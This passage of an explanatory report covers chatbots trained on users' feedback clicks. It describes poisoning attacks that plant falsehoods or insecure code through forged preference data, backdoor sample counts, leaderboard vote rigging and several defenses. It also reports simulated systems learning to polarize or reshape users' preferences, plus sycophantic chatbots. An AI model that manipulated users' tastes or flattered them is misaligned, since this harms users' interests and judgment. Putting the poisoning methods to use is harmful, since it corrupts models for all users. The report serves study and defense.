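The last row is an upper bound, since no chatbot user can write training examples directly. The results for ordinary users are also weaker than they look, because a model picking at random between the two statements would favor the falsehood half the time. The simpler prompts took the model from rejecting the falsehood to being roughly indifferent, and the better prompts gave it a moderate preference for the falsehood.

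The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are mostly what chatbot users ask. In later tests with GPT-4o as the judge, the model's open-ended answers barely changed, except that it wrote insecure code 60% of the time when the attacker rewarded code that skipped a security check on websites. That attack probably needs more clicks than the others. In the original code experiment, 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples (40%) were poisoned, far more than the few hundred the researchers mention in their discussion.

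The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 60% throughout, so a company that ran only such tests would not notice the attack. The revised version of *LLM Hypnosis*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR lists for 2026, adds that the attack also works with Direct Preference Optimization, so the weakness is not limited to KTO. But all the experiments used one small model and a handful of falsehoods, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already filter out malicious feedback.

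### Whether the number of false clicks matters more than their share

In the wag experiment, the attacker supplied 10% of the training examples, which is a very high share for a popular chatbot. If a company collected 500,000 sincere labels a week, an attacker would need about 56,000 clicks that week to reach 10%. An attacker who clicked 200 times would supply only 0.04% of the labels.

Hilel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They tested this with four false news headlines, including one about an emergency rise in American interest rates. They varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback and trained the model 240 times for each combination.

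| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Poisoned share | Model favored the false headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 85% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% | 73% |

With five times as much ordinary feedback, the attack's effect fell from 58 percentage points to 41. The poisoned share fell much more steeply, by almost three quarters. This result supports the argument within this range, but it doesn't show what 1,000 false clicks would do among half a million.

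The researchers also cite a much larger experiment on a different kind of attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included malicious documents. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same regardless of the dataset's size, and they found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Their attacker wrote the documents, whereas a chatbot user has to get the model to write the falsehood.

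By contrast, on public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' preferences, the number of rigged votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes already cast, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). A leaderboard with ten times as many honest votes therefore takes about ten times as many rigged votes to manipulate.

These findings are compatible if an attack's success depends on how much sincere feedback concerns the same thing. Every vote on a leaderboard affects the same ranking, so honest votes directly counteract rigged ones. Ordinary documents seldom contain the trigger for a backdoor, so adding more of them does little to weaken it. The ordinary feedback in the headline experiment was likewise about unrelated questions. The formula $\log(1+m/u)$ implies the same pattern, since $u$ counts only sincere clicks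 on the same kind of answer. An attacker would therefore do better to target a small company or an obscure medicine than a subject that thousands of people rate every day.

The number of forged comparisons an attacker needs also depends on the size of the intended change. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives mathematical bounds on this number. When training penalizes moving away from the reference model, the number depends on the size of that penalty, the existing data, and how far the attacker's goal is from the reference model's behavior. Compared with training through a reward model, Direct Preference Optimization tends to keep the model closer to its starting point, and this difference grows as the goal gets further away. The paper's attacker also writes the examples, so the exact bounds do not apply to someone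 who can only click.

### Exaggerating a sincere opinion

People who know that a system learns from them may change their behavior to influence it. Some avoid playing a video they are curious about because they do not want to see more like it. LaunchCast listeners had a similar incentive to give the lowest rating to songs they found merely dull.

A thumbs button cannot record how strongly a user feels, but a user can exaggerate by clicking more often or by pressing thumbs down on acceptable answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how raters can gain from exaggerating when training seeks the best average result for everyone. The paper studies annotators who compare answers, but users who click have the same incentive.

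In one example, two raters judge two styles of answering. The balanced style is worth 0.5 to each rater. The one-sided style is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. If both are honest, training selects the balanced style, because its total value is 1 and the other's is 0.75. If the first rater falsely rates the balanced style as worthless, its reported total drops to 0.5 and training selects the one-sided style. The first rater gains 0.25 from the lie, and the second loses 0.5.

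Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can eliminate almost all the benefit training could have delivered. This result is a warning about the method, but it doesn't predict what will happen in practice, because the worst case requires a rater with extreme influence over something the other raters don't care about.

People can also gain influence while clicking honestly, by choosing which questions to ask. Fleisig and colleagues simulated voters who always picked the answer that most people would prefer but chose their questions to favor one model. When these voters asked only in Croatian, for example, a small Llama model rose from 38th place to 23rd. A chatbot's admirers could similarly ask only about subjects it handles the way they like and press thumbs up each time. Checking for false or unusual ratings would not reveal this.

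An individual chatbot user has less reason to do any of this than a radio listener. When a company trains one model for everyone, one person's clicks hardly affect the answers they get later. A business or a political campaign has a stronger incentive, because it benefits from changing the chatbot's answers to other people.

### Fake profiles and rigged votes

Online shops and film sites have long dealt with fake ratings. In a shilling attack, someone creates fake customer profiles to promote a product or damage a rival's. Many recommender systems suggest things that similar customers liked, so attackers make their profiles resemble real customers' by giving popular items ordinary ratings. They then give the target the highest or lowest rating. The attack works best on items with few genuine ratings, just as false clicks work best on rarely discussed subjects.

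An attacker could run chatbot accounts that rate recipes and homework help normally and give false ratings only to answers about one company. This would take more effort than rating films, because each click requires a conversation, but software could hold the conversations.

Recent research on coordinated voting has focused on Chatbot Arena, which hides the models' names until people have voted. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can identify a particular model's answers with more than 95% accuracy and vote for that model whenever they recognize it. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 rigged votes. Moving the bottom model up four places took only 381, partly because it had fewer genuine votes.

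Getting the fifth-ranked model to the top also required about 206,000 prompts, because the Arena picks models at random and the target seldom appeared. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the target to appear, because a vote between two other models can also shift the target's ranking by lowering a rival's score. By rigging every vote, an attacker could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes.

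Someone who tries to poison a chatbot through clicks avoids the obstacles to rigging votes on the Arena, because they know which chatbot is answering and can raise the chosen subject in every conversation. But they have more trouble telling whether the attack is working. A vote-rigger can check the Arena's published rankings, while someone who clicks falsely has to wait for a new version of the chatbot, without knowing whether the company used the clicks at all.

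### Whether anyone has poisoned a deployed chatbot this way

Hilel and colleagues attacked a model they had trained themselves. Neither they nor the studies of leaderboards report a case of someone poisoning a deployed chatbot through clicks. Chatbot Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues in 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings.

In 2016, users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, to post abuse within a day of its release. They did this through messages rather than clicks, so the case shows that people will sabotage a chatbot when they can, but not that clicks are an effective way to do it.

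Outsiders would find it hard to confirm a case of poisoning through clicks, because a chatbot that repeats a falsehood may have learned it from a web page or made it up. Only the company has the click records that could settle the question. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that attacks are not happening.

### Making false clicks more expensive

One defense is to limit how many clicks count from each account. Huang, Nasr and colleagues work out what such limits cost an attacker. For $N$ false votes, with at most $m$ from each account, the cost is

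$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $c_{\text{account}}$ is the price of an account and $c_{\text{action}}$ is the cost of casting one vote. The brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. The last term is the cost of learning to recognize the target model, which was about $440 in the paper's experiments and made up nearly the whole cost without defenses. Someone who already knows which chatbot they are rating would not pay it.

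Suppose an attacker wants 200 false clicks and each account costs $2 (an invented price). If the developer counts at most five clicks per account, the attacker needs 40 accounts, which cost $80. Counting only one click per account raises that to 200 accounts and $400. Neither sum would deter a business that expects to gain customers. Requiring a phone number would make accounts more expensive but would also put off some genuine users.

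A limit on clicks also reduces the influence of heavy users. It does nothing against a large group of real supporters, because they already have their own accounts. Making people solve a puzzle before each click would slow down automated clicking, but few sincere users click at all, and the puzzle would probably put off many of them.

### Deciding which users to trust

Meta's researchers studied a different defense around the time they opened BlenderBot 3 to the public. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) divided users into "helpers" and "trolls" and asked how a system could learn from the helpers alone. In their test, simulated users each labeled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were trolls, and most trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

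The researchers trained several models on different parts of the data and had each one predict the labels it had not seen. A label that disagreed with the prediction was suspicious, and a user with many such labels was probably a troll. The table shows the error rate of the final safety classifier. The last column covers trolls who submitted only subtly abusive messages and labeled all of them safe.

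| Training method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who label subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all labels | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove every troll's data (known in advance) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging users by their whole record worked well against ordinary trolls and did little harm when there were no trolls. It did more harm than good against the trolls in the last column. Those trolls most resemble someone planting a falsehood, because their examples are all consistent with each other and no sincere user has labeled anything similar.

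Ju and colleagues also looked at real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, and about two fifths of those to be rude or inappropriate. Here too, considering a user's other messages helped to identify the bad ones. Because these data cover messages rather than clicks, they do not show how many clicks were malicious. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) said in *BlenderBot 3*, their report on the chatbot, that they planned to filter future training data by user.

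Most users click thumbs too rarely to build up the record that a trust score needs, and a patient attacker can build a good record by clicking honestly on other subjects. Trust scores also treat disagreement with a model as a warning sign, yet some of the most useful feedback comes from users who notice faults that models miss. The method can therefore give a user who is right about an unusual subject the same low score as a troll.

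Privacy protections such as Anthropic's and Google's also make it harder to score users' reliability, because a developer needs to know which clicks came from the same person. It could calculate the scores before unlinking the clicks from users, but then it couldn't find and discard an attacker's earlier clicks.

When raters give feedback over a long period, the developer can keep adjusting how much weight each rater's feedback gets. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to do this that gives raters a reason to be truthful. It requires finding out who is most accurate, which is easier for facts than for opinions.

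### Looking for unusual patterns

A developer can also compare each account's clicks with those of typical users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues designed such a test for leaderboard votes. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favorite model was absent, but attackers could escape by voting in line with the published rankings. The researchers proposed publishing slightly altered rankings, so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the leaderboard less accurate.

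Click totals for chatbots are not public, so typical behavior would be harder for an attacker to imitate. False alarms are still a problem because the test flags an account if an honest user would look that unusual less than 1% of the time. Among a million honest users, it would flag about 10,000.

The attacker's prompts may be easier to spot than the clicks. In the attack Hilel and colleagues describe, the user has to introduce the falsehood before the model can repeat it. A developer could leave out rated answers that mainly repeat a claim from the user's message. This filter would also remove many ordinary conversations, because people often ask chatbots to translate, shorten or correct their text. The developer could keep those ratings for judging style and exclude them only from training that could affect the model's factual claims. Hilel and colleagues did not test this or any other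 defense, so their work doesn't show how easily an attacker could get around it.

### Removing the reward for exaggeration

Identifying bad users does not help much against people who exaggerate real opinions, but using the median, or middle rating, instead of the average can. Suppose five people rate how cautious a chatbot should be from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average and the median are both 4. If the person who wants 6 claims to want 10, the average rises to 4.8 but the median stays at 4, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating when the median is used.

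Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to training. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes each feature's median across raters, and picks the model that would do best under cautious assumptions about errors in those estimates. They prove that a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons from that rater. With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, the result also approaches the best possible average.

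They also prove that, with $k$ raters, any method that completely removes the incentive to lie may deliver as little as $1/k$ of the achievable benefit in the worst case. This follows from a classic theorem about elections, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater's preferences or choose between only two fixed options. The median method avoids this result by allowing a small incentive to lie and by assuming that training can adjust each feature of the answers independently.

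That assumption is doubtful for a chatbot, where a warmer tone may also bring more agreement. The larger obstacle is that $n$ can be very small. An annotator may make thousands of comparisons, but someone who presses thumbs up twice a year provides almost no information about what they value, so the mathematical guarantee means little. A developer could group similar users and treat each group as one rater, but an attacker could try to join or create a group.

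A median offers only partial protection against coordination. If 200 coordinated raters join 1,000 sincere ones and all demand the same extreme, the median moves to the 60th percentile of sincere opinion. If the coordinated raters outnumber the sincere ones, as they might on a rare subject, they decide the result.

Another approach is to prove a limit on the damage in advance, which researchers call certified robustness. For example, if ratings range from −1 to 1 and at most a sixth of them are false, the false ratings can move the average by no more than a third of a point. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate such limits for attackers who watch the system learn and adapt their next moves. This setting applies to companies that repeatedly retrain on new feedback. The calculations also let a developer choose how much accuracy to give up for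 greater robustness.

Bose and colleagues have worked this out only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than a chatbot. The developer must also assume a maximum share of false data. A sixth might be a cautious assumption across all clicks, but on a subject with only 20 sincere thumbs up, 200 false ones would make up 91% of the total.

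## How models and users change over repeated rounds of training

Companies that train on users' feedback tend to repeat the process, as Cursor and Meta do. Each version's answers influence who keeps using the chatbot, what they ask and what they come to like. These users' clicks then help train the next version, which creates a feedback loop.

Over many rounds of training, the model can drift, the mix of users can change, and the tastes of the users who stay can shift. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues on how a system can earn more reward by attracting users who are easier to please or by changing the users it already has.

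A change in the mix of users can mislead a developer. Suppose half of a chatbot's users enjoy flattery and half dislike it. The chatbot flatters them, and each month it keeps 90% of those who enjoy flattery but only 70% of those who dislike it. If nobody new joins, people who enjoy flattery make up 82% of the remaining users after six months. If those who enjoy flattery approve of 80% of answers and the others approve of 40%, average approval rises from 60% to 73%, although neither the model nor anyone's taste has changed. A reward model trained on the remaining users' clicks would also favor flattery more than one trained on the original users' clicks.

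### How small changes in the model add up

Even if users never change, a model can move a long way in small steps. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers use a certain style, and that the style's advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, is 0.5. Under the formula for the best new policy, one round of training multiplies the odds of the style by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, which raises its share to 15.5%. If the developer then makes the new model the reference for the next round and the reward stays the same, the odds grow by the same factor again. With $s_t$ as the style's share after $t$ rounds,

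$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}=e^{0.5t}\,\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

| Rounds of training | Share if each new model becomes the reference | Share if the original model stays the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 15.5% |

The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. Five rounds with a given $\beta$ have the same effect as one round with $\beta/5$.

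The same thing can happen without a reward model or a penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a system that shows users $K$ outputs, lets them pick one, and trains the next model to imitate the picks. Some image generators do this with sets of four images. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds are equivalent to one round of reinforcement learning with $\beta=1/t$. A small $K$ slows the process, because no output can become more than $K$ times as likely in one round. But if the rounds continue indefinitely, the model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs.

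Ferbach and colleagues also trained an image generator repeatedly on its own pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes. To simulate users' preferences, they favored pictures that an image classifier could identify confidently. This rule was not based on the kind of object shown, yet the proportions of the ten kinds became increasingly unequal. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

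Mixing in examples from a fixed source can provably limit the total drift, provided that users' picks make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. Simple arithmetic gives a cruder limit. If half of the examples in every round come from the original model, and each new model reproduces its training mix, a style that began in 10% of outputs cannot exceed 55%.

### Whether fresh clicks correct the drift

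In the compounding example, the reward never changes, but a developer can train a new reward model on fresh clicks in each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this kind of retraining in simulations where a "gold-standard" reward model supplied the true judgments. Over successive rounds, the trained reward models came closer to the gold standard, and the chatbot had less opportunity to exploit their errors. The improvement leveled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original chatbot was the most robust approach, although it limited how much the chatbot could change.

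Retraining the reward model on new clicks can correct its errors in predicting clicks, such as overrating a style that users had never seen. However, retraining cannot correct users' preference for answers that are pleasing but wrong, and the model may reproduce that preference more accurately.

Each new round of feedback also gives malicious users another chance to influence the model. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model can keep improving despite some malicious picks as long as the reward behind the picks correlates positively with what genuine users value. If the correlation turns negative, the benefit to users can rise and fall from round to round instead of approaching its maximum.

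There is some evidence of drift in real models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to the same 100 prompts. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behavior, such as simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. Clicks may have contributed, but the comparison can't separate their effect from those of changes in training data, instructions or other rewards.

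### When tastes reinforce themselves

Researchers have studied changes in users' tastes mostly through recommender systems. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in item $a$ at step $t$ by a number $\mu_t(a)$. In their simulations, the user clicks on a recommended item with probability $\sigma(\mu_t(a))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The interest then changes by

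$$\mu_{t+1}(a)-\mu_t(a)=\begin{cases}\delta(a) & \text{if the user clicks}\\[2pt] -\delta(a) & \text{if the user does not click}\end{cases}$$

Interest changes by an average of $\delta(a)\,[2\sigma(\mu_t(a))-1]$ per recommendation. If $\delta(a)$ is positive, interest moves away from zero on average, and it moves faster the further from zero it already is. At $\mu=1$ the user clicks 73% of the time and interest rises by an average of $0.46\delta$. At $\mu=3$ the user clicks 95% of the time and the average rise is $0.91\delta$. Negative interest likewise becomes more negative.

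Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of degeneracy, both of which must occur with probability one:

$$\text{weak: }\limsup_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|_2=\infty\qquad\text{strong: }\lim_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|_2=\infty$$

The expression $\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|_2$ is the straight-line distance between the user's current and initial interests across all items. Under weak degeneracy, this distance eventually exceeds any given limit but may shrink again afterward, while under strong degeneracy it eventually stays above any given limit.

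The theorems concern an item that the system never stops recommending. Roughly, weak degeneracy occurs if high interest always has some chance of rising further and low interest of falling further. Strong degeneracy occurs if, in addition, the size of each change is limited and extreme interest becomes more extreme by at least some fixed amount on average.

The conditions for weak degeneracy are mild enough to hold even if a user's interest rises and falls at random, regardless of what they click on. Strong degeneracy is therefore better evidence of a self-reinforcing taste. Strong degeneracy also depends on people coming to like what they click on. If they tire of it instead, $\delta$ is negative and interest moves back toward zero on average.

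Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that recommended five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Every method except random selection soon narrowed its recommendations to the same few items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed with them. A system given the user's exact interests caused this narrowing faster than systems that learned them from clicks. Random recommendations slowed the narrowing but did not stop it. The researchers suggest that systems should keep exploring at random and add new items at a steady rate.

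That remedy would be harder to apply to a chatbot. Conversations constantly move to new subjects, but this does not limit how often a user encounters a style such as flattery, which can appear in answers on any subject.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, extended the model by letting people's interests fluctuate. Random fluctuations did not stop the feedback loop, but it was limited when people's interests occasionally reset, for instance because they had satisfied their curiosity or moved on to something else. More frequent and more complete resets lowered the limit.

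Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show why high ratings can be misleading when tastes change. In their model, a person's taste moves toward content they like and away from content they dislike. Affinity, the match between a person and an item, ranges from −1 to 1. Let $a_t$ be a person's affinity for one item after the system has recommended it $t$ times, and let $\eta$ measure how easily their taste changes. Then

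$$\frac{1}{a_t^2}-1=(1+\eta)^{-2t}\left(\frac{1}{a_0^2}-1\right)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, an affinity that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.74 after 25 recommendations and 0.996 after 50. The system can therefore get almost perfect ratings by repeatedly recommending something the person barely liked initially. Dean and Morgenstern also design recommendations that keep tastes roughly constant, which is possible in their model if the available content is varied enough.

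These results come from mathematics and simulated users, but evidence from real people is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens, a film-rating site, in which the films recommended and the films people rated became less diverse over time. They also cite a study of Facebook in which people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) note in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* that MovieLens users who followed the narrowing recommendations had a positive experience. The narrowing may have done them no harm, but a satisfaction rating would not have revealed that it was happening.

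### Systems that gain by changing people's preferences

A recommender system that looks several steps ahead can learn that some people are easier to please after their tastes have changed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. The users all started in roughly the same place. The researchers made users more predictable in two other areas of the circle, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there.

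The study compared three systems. The first was short-sighted and trained to maximize immediate engagement. The second was trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. The third also used reinforcement learning, but its reward gave equal weight to the three measures in the table. "Natural" preferences are those users would have developed if they had received random recommendations.

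| Value of the chosen items, according to | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty for shifting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users' natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system did best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its choices were worthless when judged by users' initial preferences. The short-sighted system also changed users, but less. Companies cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from past choices. A penalized system trained with this model did almost as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures.

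The simulation shows that the incentive can produce this behavior. It does not measure how often this happens in real products, because the researchers deliberately set it up so that changing users increased reward. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their penalty is conservative and may discourage harmless changes. For example, it could discourage a chatbot from helping a student enjoy algebra, because that changes the student's preferences.

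Kasirzadeh and Evans call a related problem "user tampering". A system can learn user tampering if it can increase its later reward by influencing people's preferences. It exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition does not require the system to have any concept of manipulation.

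Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each session, the system made 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources and earned a reward for each click. The strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on centrist and right-wing articles 10% of the time each. Based on research into social media, the simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side increase users' attachment to their own side.

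The system learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of a session identifying whether a user favored the left or the right. During the second quarter, it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, even though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it recommended articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It did not use this polarizing tactic on the centrist, for whom it would not have worked.

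A simple alternative to the polarizing strategy earned about as much reward. It recommended articles at random for a third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Training still repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy, which suggests that a system can learn a harmful strategy even without a large advantage in reward. However, the experiment was very small, and its result depends on the assumed effect of opposing articles.

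Ordinary training on clicks scores each answer separately, so it doesn't reward a chatbot for giving an unpopular answer now to make a user easier to please next week. Rewarding the chatbot for what users do next week would create that incentive. A company could create a weaker form of it by choosing between versions with A/B tests that run for several weeks, because a version that makes users easier to please may win.

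### People who used chatbots for several weeks

Recent experiments have followed real people long enough to see some of their reactions change. Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking.

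After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the others more so. They found both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

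Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had not measurably helped or harmed users' emotional or social health.

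Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the experiment. People found the most relationship-seeking version less appealing than a moderate one, so training on their ratings might stop increasing this behavior at some point, though not necessarily at a level that is good for them. The typical model released in 2025 was still less relationship-seeking than the version people found most appealing.

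An earlier experiment also found that a chatbot's appeal fades. As *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes, Croes and Antheunis (2021) had people talk with a chatbot seven times over three weeks. Participants became less socially attracted to it and told it less about themselves.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested whether talking to a chatbot affects people's other relationships. The study assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Participants generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly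 less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people.

These differences are small, and the researchers chose topics where uncritical support was likely to be unwise. They found no significant effect on humility or on how well participants felt other people understood them. Still, the experiment is evidence that an agreeable chatbot can change where people want to get advice. Neither of these large experiments trained a new model on participants' reactions, so they show how people respond to a chatbot over time but not the complete feedback loop.

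### Rewarding long-term satisfaction

If immediate clicks overstate how much people will like an answer or a style later, a developer could reward long-term satisfaction instead, as OpenAI promised to do in April 2025. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests how much this might help, since the engagement advantage they measured fell by 62% over the month. If the reward advantage in the compounding example fell by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.19, the style would still spread, but much more slowly. Its share would rise from 10% to about 22% after five rounds, instead of to 57.5%.

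Later ratings can also reflect consequences, as the experiments with hindsight feedback showed. But if the chatbot has changed someone's tastes, a later survey measures satisfaction by the new tastes. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users would have rated the long-term system excellent at the end, although its choices had no value by their initial preferences.

Retention, the share of users who come back, does not show whether people return because a chatbot helps them or because they have become dependent on it. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that helpfulness and dependence can diverge, since attachment grew while enjoyment faded, but it did not measure retention because participants had a fixed schedule. The month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also linked heavier use to emotional dependence, according to *How a Chatbot's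 Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026). Whatever the cause of that link, a company that rewarded use would give the most weight to the most dependent users.

Meta chose "Love" reactions partly because they predicted whether users would stay, so training on clicks can cause some of the same problems as training on retention directly.

A theoretical model by Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), which Lankireddy and colleagues describe, illustrates the general danger of relying on users' behavior. In the model, a platform tries to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement, and the users benefit very little. Measuring content directly may be a partial remedy. After Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, direct measures of content showed an improvement that engagement figures did not.

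A chatbot developer could measure accuracy, sycophancy and users' well-being alongside satisfaction and retention. Using long-term results to decide whether to withdraw a version would be safer than training on them directly. Choosing among a few versions can still favor those that change users, but much less strongly than a training process that can try millions of answers.

### How a developer could detect drift

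Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large change. In the compounding example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between one model and the next is at most about 0.03. The five divergences sum to 0.12, but the divergence between the fifth model and the original is 0.69. A developer should therefore keep the original model and measure every new version against it, even if training uses a more recent reference model.

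A fixed set of test prompts makes this comparison easier to interpret, and the developer can keep using the same prompts after replacing the underlying model. The prompts should include user profiles and earlier conversations, because a chatbot that targets susceptible users may behave normally without them. The developer also has to keep the prompts out of training, or the model may improve on the test without improving elsewhere.

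Fixed prompts cannot reveal changes in users. For that, the developer needs regular ratings from randomly chosen users, including ratings of a fixed set of old answers. Different combinations of old and new material help to separate the causes:

| Check | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|
| New models answer the original test prompts | The model has drifted |
| The original model answers a sample of current prompts | People are asking different things |
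| The same people rate the same old answers again | Their tastes have changed |
| A new random sample of users rates the same old answers | The mix of users, their tastes, or both have changed |

Users' tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. To estimate the chatbot's effect, the developer could randomly assign some users to stay on an older version for several months and compare their ratings with everyone else's. This would be expensive, and it would be hard to justify if the older version had a known safety problem.

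The developer should also survey people who have stopped using the chatbot. In the example at the start of this section, even a random sample of current users would show approval rising from 60% to 73%, because most people who disliked flattery had already left.
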